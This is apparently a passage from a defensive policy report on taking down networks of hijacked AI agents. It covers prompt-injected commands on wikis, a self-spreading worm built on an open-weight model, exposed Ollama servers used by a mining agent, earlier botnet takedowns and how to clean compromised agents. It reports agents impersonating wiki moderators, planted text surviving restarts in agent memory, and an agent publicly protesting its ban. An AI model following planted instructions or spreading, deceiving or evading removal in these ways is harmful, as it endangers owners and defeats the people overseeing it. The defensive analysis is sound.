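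Real removals are not independent. If one company hosts all 20 copies, a single search of its servers might find them all, and the chance of complete success would be much closer to 95%. Defenders therefore gain a lot from identifying copies that share a host. But the calculation holds only if nobody posts new copies in the meantime, which was far from true on DSEWiki.

### Locking pages against new edits

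A site's owner can stop new posts while leaving the existing pages readable. On 4 September, Leitner announced that anyone who wanted to edit DSEWiki would need a password from him. This ended 25 years of open editing, but the practical loss was small because humans were making only two edits a year.

The agents made their last edits two months before the lock, so it was never tested against them. It would probably have kept them from posting on DSEWiki, but they could still have used the other sites. A lock also preserves whatever is already on the page, so the owner has to remove the attacker's text first.

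Busy wikis would lose much more by shutting out newcomers. They could instead hold a new user's edits until a person approves them, or limit the number of new pages per day. With a limit of 50, DSEWiki's moderator could have kept up. But agents could use up a shared limit before people had a chance to post, so the limit would have to apply to each user. Agents could then get around it by opening many accounts.

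Dormant sites are the best candidates for locking. A company that hosts thousands of old wikis could lock any that nobody has edited for a year and unlock them when the owner asks. This would remove many places to hide commands with little disruption to the public, and nobody would have to decide which text is malicious.

### Filtering what agents read and post

Defenders can stop agents from reading a page while leaving it up for other readers. The software around an agent could refuse to open addresses on a blocklist, or remove known commands from a page before the text reaches the model. Model providers could filter out these commands for all their customers at once. This approach would work even for commands in a blockchain record that nobody can delete.

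A filter that looks for exact sentences is easy to evade. In the AgentWorm tests, the agents reworded the worm's text as they passed it on. A filter that also catches paraphrases would block some news reports and technical articles about the attack, which a company's security team may need its agents to read. The operator can also move to an address that isn't blocked yet. Filtering therefore needs constantly updated information, just as deletion does, though one provider can apply an update much faster than 20 website owners can.

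Websites could filter agents too, if they could recognise them, by letting them read pages but not write to them. Wikipedia already accepts bots whose owners disclose them and get approval from its editors. Greig quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's demand that AI companies build systems that non-profit sites "can easily identify".

This would have helped on DSEWiki, where agents wrote the messages. It would do little against a criminal who posts orders by hand, because the hijacked agents only need to read them. An attacker's own agents could also hide that they are agents. Sites could still use it to stop agents from well-run companies from accidentally creating another message board.

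### Removing pages from search results

A search engine can remove a page from its results without the site owner's help. This protects agents that would otherwise come across the page while searching for something else, but not agents that already have its address.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its agents found DSEWiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training. If so, new agents already knew where to look, and removing the wiki from search results would not have stopped them from finding it. Removal would also have made the agents' posts harder for researchers to find, and several researchers discovered other sites by searching for the agents' phrases. Defenders would do better to collect the known copies before they ask search engines to remove a page.

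### The risk to lawful speech

Text that tells an AI agent what to do is usually legal and often useful. Many websites publish instructions for AI tools, and security researchers publish examples of attacks so that others can recognise them. A host that deleted everything resembling an instruction to an agent would remove these along with the criminals' commands.

The DSEWiki researchers put their reconstruction of the deleted pages online, with personal information removed, and Willison turned the data into a database that anyone can download. Publishing the data helped outsiders find other affected sites and check the researchers' claims. If the network had been hostile, the same archive could have put working commands back on the web. Researchers can reduce that risk by describing the commands or altering their crucial parts. CrowdStrike similarly added brackets to the address of Glassworm's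 server when publishing it, to prevent accidental connections.

Removal requests can be dishonest. Von Arx and colleagues found that agents on the wiki had impersonated its moderators. A person who wanted an embarrassing article removed could pose as a security researcher and claim that it contained hidden commands. Hosts should therefore ask for evidence, such as the log of an agent that followed the text, and keep a copy of the page in case they have to restore it. They should also tell the author about the removal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally requires hosts to give users a reason for taking down their content.

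In the United States, a court order to delete a text can raise questions under the First Amendment, which restricts the government. A website that removes the same text under its own rules generally faces no such limit. Private removal is faster, but there may be no judge to check the evidence and no public record of what was removed. The Glassworm operation raised little concern about free speech because encoded server addresses express no opinion, although commands written in ordinary sentences would be harder to tell apart from speech.

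Measures against agents can affect people who use agents lawfully. In slides on bot traffic, Wikimedia acknowledged that limits on problem bots can affect everyone who reuses its content. Gizmodo reported that Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent and tried to stop it with a "killswitch". The agent's owner called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' attempts to find out who was behind the agent. The agent then published a complaint about its treatment, and the owner admitted he "might have suggested" the complaint.

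Wikipedia was entitled to enforce its rules, and the owner was still free to publish elsewhere. He would have had a stronger complaint if a search engine or a model provider had applied the same ban everywhere, because he would have had few other places to publish.

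## Agents that run on open-weight models and hijacked computers

Model providers and website owners can act only against agents that use their services. An attacker can avoid model providers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a rented or hijacked computer. Nobody can then cancel the agent's access to its model, but the agent still depends on things that other people control.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it |
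|---|---|
| Model files | The sites that distribute them, until the attacker has a copy |
| A computer with enough memory and processing power | Its owner, and the hosting company if the owner rents it |
| A network connection | The owner's network administrator and the internet provider |
| Money, if the attacker rents computers or wants a profit | Card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |

Many computers don't have enough memory to run a large model. A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. The memory it needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 4 GB, which many home computers can hold. One with 70 billion takes up 35 GB, so it needs an expensive graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models,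 or several cheaper ones.

### A worm with its own model

The worm that Guan and colleagues built runs on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Most of the computers it infects cannot run such a model, so they send their queries to infected machines that can.

The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator access to an average of 23 machines and copied itself to about 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of infection had seven generations.

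Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited stopped them, but this worm worked out a new attack for each machine. It broke into three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. It could do this because the software around the model supplied it with published security advisories.

The test network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The main runs used the laboratory's shared GPUs, so the worm did not have to install its own model. In a separate test on machines with GPUs, it installed the model and started a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

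Guan and colleagues argue that disabling any group of infected machines would not stop the worm because the others would carry on, but this depends on which machines defenders disable. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs. If defenders disconnected all five, along with the attacker's own machine, the remaining copies would have no model to query. The experiments did not test this scenario, and the copies might resume if a single infected GPU machine came back online.

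To stop such a worm, the researchers recommend finding and patching weaknesses before it arrives, dividing networks so that each machine can reach only a few others, checking authorisation for every request, and watching for the worm's traffic. Their worm did nothing to hide, but a criminal's version probably would. Matsuoka also recommends revoking stolen credentials and isolating infected machines.

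Defenders would have some time to do this. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Faster hardware will shorten that time.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack, so the researchers enforced their safety limits from outside the virtual machines. Defenders should also isolate an infected computer from the outside, for example at the network switch, because the worm could tamper with any security program on it.

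### Exposed model servers

Copies of a worm that lost their GPU machines could look for a model on other people's servers, thousands of which are open to the internet. Many of these run Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but it requires no login. If the owner changes that setting to accept outside requests, anyone on the internet can use the models or load new ones.

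In the newest count, the security firm Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and read the model lists of 7,675 Ollama servers, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Germany had the most, with 1,306.

Other counts are much higher. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers in 130 countries, but that total includes every server seen at any time during 293 days. In April 2026, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reported more than 25,000 servers from a query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

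| Count | Exposed Ollama servers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, all | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days, 36% of them only once |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, persistent core | 23,000 | Servers that produced most of the observations |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | More than 25,000 | Servers in Shodan's index |
| Rapid7, November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers found in a scan on one day |

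The persistent core matters more to a takedown than the total, because an attacker needs servers that stay online. The November figure is lower, but it was produced by a different method, so it does not show that the problem is shrinking. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI* that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months.

Strangers had left traces on 4,209 of the servers in Rapid7's scan, or 55%. Many of the traces were models whose names marked the server as tested. Rapid7 also found 1,817 servers that had fetched a model from a bare IP address. Fetching a model from a stranger's address shows that a server accepts commands from strangers and can connect to the outside, but it doesn't prove that anyone later used the server in an attack.

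Attackers find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that went online in late October and received their first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys logged 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of those addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything, so most senders were apparently only checking what was available.

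### The agent that looked for models to hijack

The cryptocurrency-mining agent that became public in October 2026 was meant to run on such servers. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the security company Symantec had captured the agent's instructions over the summer with a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators sent the decoy their entire prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out.

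The prompt told the model to scan for new targets, break into web software, steal databases and passwords, and install mining programs. The model was supposed to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request also described about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet. A day later, a request from another address contained a script to install mining software, apparently on servers for security cameras.

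The decoy ran neither the prompt nor the script, so the case shows what the operators wanted, but not how many victims they had or whether a hijacked model could follow such a long plan. Many exposed models would probably struggle to do so because they are small. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which takes up 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Others have tried the same approach. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* describes someone who connected a kit of more than 150 hacking tools to an exposed Ollama server in March. In June, the cloud security firm Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Shutting down one of these servers does little to hinder an attacker as long as thousands of others are available.

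### Cloud and hosting companies

SentinelLABS traced 32% of the exposed servers to the largest cloud companies. These companies can stop a machine, revoke its credentials or disconnect it from the network. A worm that controls the machine cannot prevent this, because the companies act from outside it.

A hosting company can stop a machine in minutes, but finding the right one may take much longer. The company can see who pays for the machine, how much data it sends and how hard its GPU is working, but it does not normally see what the model is doing. Heavy use does not identify an attacker, because many lawful customers also run a GPU at full load for a week. The company will usually need outside evidence, such as a victim's logs showing the attacking IP address and the time.

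If a hosting company shuts down the wrong machine, it can take a customer's business offline. Even when the company picks the right machine, the customer may be another victim and would want it to act quickly without deleting anything. Cutting the machine's network connection and saving a copy of its disk stops the attack while keeping the customer's data and the evidence.

Smaller hosts are harder to rely on. SentinelLABS points out that cheap rented servers often lack the controls available at a large cloud company. If a host refuses to help, investigators need a seizure order from a court in the right country.

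### Internet providers and owners of exposed servers

Another 32% of the exposed servers were on telecom and home networks, where the internet provider is often the only company with a connection to the owner. The provider can warn the customer, as it would after a sinkhole operation, or disconnect them within minutes. Disconnection may cut off a household's phone calls and work because of one computer.

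Providers could do less damage by blocking incoming connections to port 11434, which Ollama uses by default. This would cut off outside access to most exposed home servers on a network at once, without the provider having to identify their owners. It would inconvenience people who deliberately use their home model from elsewhere, though they could switch to a private connection with a login. Servers on other ports would remain open, and the block would not remove an agent that was already running.

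A provider also misses a lot of the traffic. Messages between two computers inside the same company never reach it, so it would not have seen the worm spread through the test network. Attackers can disguise outgoing traffic too. Akamai analysed a mining program on Ollama servers that sent its traffic through a peer-to-peer pool, so the usual way of blocking mining connections did not work.

The owners of exposed servers are in the best position to act because they can disconnect the computer immediately and inspect everything on it, and a mistake disrupts only their own service. But getting them to look is difficult. Some of the markers Rapid7 found dated from June and were still there in November. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, so it can be unclear whom to warn.

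Some of these servers may still depend on a provider. Cornelißen notes that 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account without exploiting any flaw, and Ollama could cut off that access. Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in.

### Sites that distribute model files

A site that distributes models can delete a file within minutes, but this only stops new downloads from that site. Existing copies remain, and the attacker can put them on another server. An infected computer could also pass its copy to the next one. The site's logs may show who downloaded the file, but not what they did with it.

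Deleting a popular model would mostly harm lawful users. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families in the SentinelLABS study, and a criminal's copy of Llama is the same file that thousands of lawful users have. Deletion makes more sense when a particular file contains hidden malware, because lawful users need protection from it too.

A computer's owner can interfere with the download more effectively than the site hosting the model can. A 40 GB model takes about 53 minutes to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, long enough for a monitoring program to raise an alarm. If the owner allows downloads only from approved sites, an attacker cannot load a model from any other site.

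### Payment services

Payment services can affect attackers who rent computers or want to make money. A card company can refuse a payment to a hosting company immediately, but it sees only the amount and the names of the two parties. If it blocks the wrong customer, that customer may lose a server over an unpaid bill. Blocking payments to hosting companies has no effect on an attacker who uses only hijacked machines.

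Mining profits are harder to stop. The script that Symantec captured would have mined Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, and no company can freeze a Monero wallet. An exchange can refuse to convert the coins into ordinary money, but only after the mining has happened, possibly months earlier. The exchange may also be unable to tell a criminal's coins from anyone else's, so a strict policy would shut out lawful users too.

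Preventing a mining operation from cashing out could help in the long run, because its operators would have little reason to continue. It would not stop a spy, a vandal, or a worm that was already spreading.

### Last-resort proposals

If an agent network spread faster than owners could isolate their machines, governments might consider disabling infrastructure that everyone uses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written in 2025 for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Vermeer examined three options. One was to detonate nuclear weapons high above the earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The others were to shut down the global internet and to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

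None of the three is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), which summarises the study. A pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation. A complete internet shutdown would devastate the economy and is nearly impossible because the network is so widely distributed. The study also found it highly uncertain whether any of these measures would work.

Newer evidence on worms is another reason to doubt that an internet shutdown would work. Guan and colleagues' worm spread through a network with no real internet connection, only a store of files saved in advance. A shutdown might keep such a worm from moving between companies, but the worm could keep spreading inside each one, and defenders would lose their usual means of sharing warnings and patches.

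In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to the threat. For a hostile AI system, the mildest measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The most extreme measures, cutting off electricity and industrial production, would cause catastrophic damage, and governments would use them only to prevent an existential disaster. For accidents, such as many agents getting out of control without hostile intent, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

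A criminal network of hijacked agents would call for the mildest measures. But one of Gruetzemacher's warnings applies at every level: if defenders lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they return to where they started, because dormant copies can survive on scattered devices.

Governments would also need to know who was responsible. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They concluded that they needed to attribute the attack properly before they could shape an international response. Agents that run on hijacked computers make attribution harder because there is no customer account to trace.

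### How open models help defenders

Nobody can recall the open-weight models already in circulation, but governments could still restrict future ones. The main argument against doing so is that defenders need these models too. Guan and colleagues suggest that companies use the same kind of AI reasoning to find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does. With a downloaded model, a company can do this without sending a list of its security holes to an outside provider or having the provider mistake the work for an attack.

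Open models could also make a takedown easier to plan. Defenders who capture an agent that runs on an open model can download the same model, study how the agent behaves, and measure how often a corrective instruction fails before they ask a judge to approve it. With a commercial model, they would need the provider's permission, and the provider might change the model before the operation.

The counterargument is that attackers can act on the flaws they find sooner than defenders can. A worm can use a flaw as soon as it has a working attack, whereas a company has to test a patch and install it on every affected machine without breaking anything. Guan and colleagues therefore call for faster ways to check patches as well as better ways to find flaws.

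Open models also help some defenders more than others. A large company with a security team can use one to search its network every night, but the owner of a forgotten Ollama server will not, and an attacker may use that server against the company. This strengthens the argument for helping such owners directly, through safer default settings and warnings from their internet providers.

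## Cleaning up after a takedown and preventing regrowth

When defenders cut a botnet's command channel, the malware stays on the infected machines, along with the weak password or unpatched flaw that let it in. The operator may find another way to reach the machines. Even if the operator doesn't, other criminals can exploit the same weakness and add them to their own botnets.

### What happened to Rapper Bot's devices

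On 6 August 2025, US investigators searched the Oregon home of 22-year-old Ethan Foltz and took control of Rapper Bot. Foltz had allegedly built this botnet from hacked video recorders and Wi-Fi routers and rented it to people who wanted to flood websites with traffic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* states that companies had reported no further Rapper Bot attacks by the time prosecutors announced the charges.

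*The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* (McMillan, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the takedown had freed as many as 95,000 devices. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, told McMillan that other criminals raced to hijack them and that a rival botnet, Aisuru, got more than a quarter. Aisuru immediately began launching record-breaking attacks. The article identifies the dismantled botnet by its alleged operator, a 22-year-old from Oregon, which matches the Rapper Bot case. It credits the FBI with the takedown, but according to the Justice Department, the Pentagon's criminal investigators took control of the botnet.

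Prosecutors wrote that Rapper Bot used roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports a government estimate of 65,000 just before the arrest. A quarter of the devices would therefore be about 16,000 to 24,000.

Such devices can often belong to only one botnet at a time, so botnets compete for them. The criminal complaint against Foltz noted that Aisuru seemed to shrink while Rapper Bot grew. The takedown of Rapper Bot removed a competitor to Aisuru and left the devices as easy to hack as before. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no attempt to clean or patch them.

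The captured devices explain only a small part of Aisuru's later size. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by late October its operators were renting out hundreds of thousands of devices. After the March 2026 operation against Aisuru and three other botnets, Randolph Barr of the security firm Cequence told Security Boulevard that "the devices and business model remain, so reconstitution is likely" (*DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn*, 2026).

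### Emotet and TrickBot

Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam and sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021 they took over its servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file during one of Emotet's scheduled updates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The file stopped the operators from communicating with the computers, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

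The police file was also set to uninstall Emotet, but only at 1 p.m. on 25 April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* explains that the German federal police wanted time to collect evidence and identify victims, so that the owners could clean their computers completely. The uninstaller deleted the entries that made Emotet start with the computer, then tried and failed to move the program file. The infection was inactive, but the file apparently stayed on the disk.

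It is unclear how many computers the police cleaned. The 1.6 million in the Justice Department's announcement is the number of computers that appeared to have been infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021, which investigators identified by IP address. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number that received the uninstaller at roughly one million. The German police said they had redirected more than 50,000 systems to their own servers. Their figure is probably the best guide, because they could see which computers made contact.

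Emotet returned that November. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators did not need to find the old infections (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021)).

TrickBot had survived its own takedown in October 2020, when Microsoft and its partners attacked its command servers but did not clean the infected computers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point found it still active a year later and saw its bots installing Emotet. A botnet that defenders had disrupted but not cleaned thus helped to restart Emotet, which they had cleaned. Without TrickBot, Emotet's operators might have bought access from somebody else, but they would have had to find a seller.

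Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted few bots in the new Emotet until mid-January 2022, but about 130,000 in 179 countries by early March. This is far below the earlier 1.6 million, although the two counts covered different periods and used different methods. The takedown and clean-up kept Emotet away for nearly ten months and small for about two more.

A change to Microsoft Office seems to have hurt the new botnet more. Emotet had relied on Word and Excel attachments containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. In July 2022 Microsoft finished blocking macros in documents from the internet. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), from the security firm ESET, reports a sharp drop in infections and no significant activity that summer. The operators tried other types of attachment, including OneNote files, but their campaigns shrank, and the botnet went quiet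 in April 2023. ESET thought the operators had probably failed to find a method that worked as well. It also mentioned rumours that somebody had sold the botnet, so the macro change may not fully explain the decline.

### Qakbot and PlugX

Qakbot, like Emotet, gave ransomware gangs a way into companies' networks. On 25 August 2023 the FBI began redirecting its traffic to government servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, but KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that the operation removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers, at most about one in seven.

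The larger number comes from the criminals' own database. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* explains that the database covered infections from July 2019 to August 2023. Many of those computers had probably been replaced or repaired by the time the FBI acted.

Removing the malware also stopped victims' computers from contacting a sinkhole, so Shadowserver had to use the captured database to warn network owners. The warning still mattered because the uninstaller removed only Qakbot. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* cautioned that the same computers might belong to other botnets too.

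Qakbot was back three months after its takedown was announced, Lyons wrote in *The Register*, although a US attorney had said at the announcement that the seizures would prevent its return. Its alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, also found methods that needed no botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, his group used "spam bomb" attacks, flooding employees with email and tricking them into granting access to company computers. The indictment alleges that he was still doing this in January 2025.

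The FBI's operation against PlugX was smaller and more precise. PlugX is a spying tool, and this version belonged to a hacking group that the US government links to China. French police and the security firm Sekoia had taken over the server that sent it commands, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested that command, obtained warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, and then used the command on about 4,258 computers in the United States. The Justice Department announced the result in January 2025, and the FBI asked internet providers to notify the owners. This version of PlugX spread on USB sticks, so an infected stick could reinfect a cleaned computer.

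| Operation | What defenders did to infected computers | Computers cleaned | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | No clean-up | None | TrickBot survived and later installed Emotet. |
| Emotet, January to April 2021 | Isolated them with a police file, which later uninstalled the malware | More than 50,000 (German police) or roughly one million (SecurityWeek) | A new botnet appeared in November 2021 and had about 130,000 bots by March 2022. |
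| Qakbot, August 2023 | Sent an uninstaller from FBI servers | Tens of thousands | Qakbot returned within three months, and its alleged leader also used other methods. |
| PlugX, 2024 to January 2025 | Used the malware's own delete command | About 4,258 in the United States | Unknown |

The four cases suggest that cleaning protects current victims better than it prevents a new botnet. Cleaning removes one program from one set of machines, while the operators keep their code, contacts and often their money. Four cases are too few to measure how much cleaning helps, especially since the operators had different skills and resources.

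### How quickly seized services return

Better measurements exist for booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) used five months of traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers to study the seizure of 15 booters in December 2018. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter was soon running again under a new domain.

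*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger campaign. Police seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022 and of 11 in May 2023, nine of which had also had domains seized in December. The researchers checked active booters weekly and could see traffic to the seized domains because they hosted the police notice shown to visitors. They compared these data with millions of attack records from decoy servers and a security company.

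| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer | Minimal |

The seizures affected the number of attacks for about six weeks at most. Operators also seemed to get faster at setting up new sites, though the samples are too small to be sure. The seizures did more lasting harm to individual businesses. Sites that came back had 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the market.

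These results apply only partly to botnets. Booters lost customers because people had to find the new address and decide whether to trust it, but an infected machine that already has a backup address will connect to it automatically. A botnet whose channel reopens within a day could therefore recover more completely than a booter, unless somebody cleans the machines first.

### Why restarting an agent is not enough

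Some malware exists only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on removes it. But SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026) describes malware that uses restarts to survive. It exploits a timer, built into many devices, that restarts them if they freeze. If somebody stops Tengu's main process, the timer runs out and the device restarts, which reactivates the malware.

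Restarting an agent clears its current conversation, which is enough if the agent read a malicious web page once and saved nothing. But if the attacker's text is in the notes or standing instructions that the agent loads at every start, the agent will load it again after the restart, as happened with AgentWorm.

Planted text can also survive outside the agent. A hijacked agent may have copied it into a shared document, a calendar entry or a project's instructions for coding assistants. If the owner deletes the agent and installs a new one, the same text could hijack the new agent as soon as it opens the document.

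A few missed documents can be enough to hijack an agent again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of opening a particular document on any day and follows the planted text half the time. The document has a 5% chance per day of hijacking the agent again. With *k* such documents, the chance of at least one new hijacking within *n* days is 1 − 0.95^(*kn*), if the events are independent. One missed document gives a 30% chance within a week and 79% within a month. Three give a 66% chance within a week and 99% within a month.

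Agents that share documents or chats need to be cleaned together. If a company cleans ten agents one at a time, those still waiting can write the malicious text back into places the clean ones read. The company should pause all ten, then clean them and their shared files before restarting any of them.

### Cleaning an agent step by step

In most of these attacks, the attacker has changed the text the model reads and gained access to the accounts the agent uses. The model itself is unchanged, so it doesn't need to be replaced. Before changing anything, the owner should stop the agent and its scheduled tasks and save a copy of its logs, memory and settings. These may be the only record of where the attack came from and what the agent did.

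The owner can then revoke the agent's keys and access tokens. A token lets the agent into a service such as email without a password, and may keep working after the owner changes the password. The owner also has to look for keys and accounts that the attacker created, and should issue new keys only after the rest of the cleanup is finished.

Malicious add-ons also have to be removed, but removing one does not undo what it has done. For example, AgentWorm's text would stay in the agent's standing instructions after the owner deleted the skill that put it there. An add-on may also have installed other add-ons.

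Memory is the hardest part to clean. An agent's notes can contain months of useful information about its owner's work, and a planted note may look like any other. Searching for the attacker's exact words will miss versions that the agent has reworded or summarised. The safest method is to restore a copy from before the attack, if the owner has one and knows when the attack began. Otherwise the owner can erase everything or read the notes by hand. Asking the agent to clean its own memory is risky, because it would have to read the planted instructions to find them and might follow them again.

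The owner should next use the logs to list everything the agent wrote or changed elsewhere since the attack, including documents, sent messages, code, email forwarding rules and the memories of other agents. The owner should also warn people who received messages from the agent, since their own agents may have read those messages.

If the agent could run commands, the attacker may have installed ordinary malware, as in the attack that Spira and colleagues described. Reinstalling the operating system is safer than searching for every change the attacker made. The owner should not copy the agent's old folder onto the new system without checking it. An agent that only read and wrote text in a sealed-off container probably doesn't need this step, though the owner should replace its container with a fresh one.

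The owner cannot do all of this alone, and others can do some of it for many agents at once:

| Step | What the owner has to do | Who else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys and tokens | List every account the agent could use | The model provider and each connected service can cancel keys and show recent use. |
| Remove add-ons | Delete the installed copies | The marketplace can warn people who downloaded an add-on, and the software maker can stop it from loading. |
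| Clean memory and instructions | Decide which notes are genuine | The software maker can keep earlier versions and show what changed. |
| Check what the agent wrote | Review the logs and warn recipients | Companies that host the documents can search for copies of the planted text. |
| Rebuild the machine | Reinstall it and restore only files that are safe | A cloud company can replace a rented machine with a clean one. |

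The model provider can cut off an agent faster than anyone else, but it can do little of the clean-up because it usually has no access to files on the owner's computer. It could make the clean-up more likely by keeping a hijacked agent suspended until the owner confirms each step, but some owners would confirm steps they hadn't done.

Emotet's history suggests that cleanup should also fix the weakness that allowed the infection. An owner who cleans an OpenClaw agent but leaves its sandbox off recreates the conditions in which AgentWorm succeeded.

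### Removing malicious add-ons from a marketplace

When a marketplace deletes a malicious add-on, new downloads stop, but copies already on people's computers keep working. OpenClaw's skills, for example, are ordinary files in a folder on the owner's machine, so removing a skill from ClawHub does not disable installed copies. Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub does not measure how many installed copies people have since removed, which is the number that matters for a clean-up.

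Microsoft has partly solved this problem for its code editor, Visual Studio Code. When it removes a malicious extension, it adds the extension to a block list, and the editor uninstalls existing copies. OpenClaw could check installed skills against a similar list each time it starts. The list should identify skills by their contents as well as their names, or an attacker could upload the same files under another name.

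The marketplace should also keep a deleted add-on's name reserved. Otherwise, another attacker can register the name and take over agents that still request it, much as Aisuru picked up Rapper Bot's devices.

### Whether forced updates could do the job of an uninstaller

Police uninstalled Emotet by taking over the criminals' update system. Defenders may not need to take over anything to clean up compromised agents, because the legitimate software maker often has an update system. An update could block known malicious skills, switch on the sandbox, and require the owner's approval before an agent changes its standing instructions. The legal basis would be stronger than for a command from police or a private defender, because the owner chose the software and may have agreed to automatic updates. An update that deletes the owner's files might go beyond that agreement, though.

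An update would be much better at closing the way in, which is the same on every machine, than at cleaning memory, which varies. A rule that deletes notes resembling the planted text would destroy some genuine notes and miss some reworded copies. The update could instead move suspicious notes to a folder the agent does not read and ask the owner to check them. It could not revoke keys at other companies or clean shared documents. Even the Emotet uninstaller, which had to remove only one known program, failed at one of its few tasks.

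Updates would also miss many agents. OpenClaw is open-source, so people can run modified copies that its maintainers don't control. Related assistants such as ZeroClaw and NanoClaw would need their own updates. An attacker whose agent can run commands could turn off updates before the maker releases a fix. Hosted agents are easier to reach because the company that runs them can change the software for all its customers at once.

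A system that can force changes on every agent would be an attractive target, since anyone who took control of it could hijack all of them with one update. The maker would need to sign each update, have each agent's software verify the signature, and require more than one employee to approve a release. It should also test each update on a small share of agents first, because a faulty one could disable thousands of agents that nobody had attacked.

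## Organisations that could coordinate action against agent networks

No organisation has the job of dismantling a network of hijacked AI agents. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the findings in November, still listed dividing responsibility among model developers, businesses that deploy agents, and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.

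Several bodies could lead part of a takedown, but few of them can make anyone else act.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can make others do | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | US federal investigators, often with foreign police | Hand over servers, domains and records, if a court agrees | A day or so for an urgent order, often after years of investigation |
| CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency | Federal staff who advise companies and local governments | Fix weaknesses, but only in federal civilian agencies | Days for a public warning |
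| Europol | National police forces | Nothing itself, because national police make the arrests and seizures | Months of preparation for each operation |
| US programme for private cyber operations | Approved companies under federal control | Nothing, but the companies may disrupt foreign criminals' systems | Unknown, because the programme is new |
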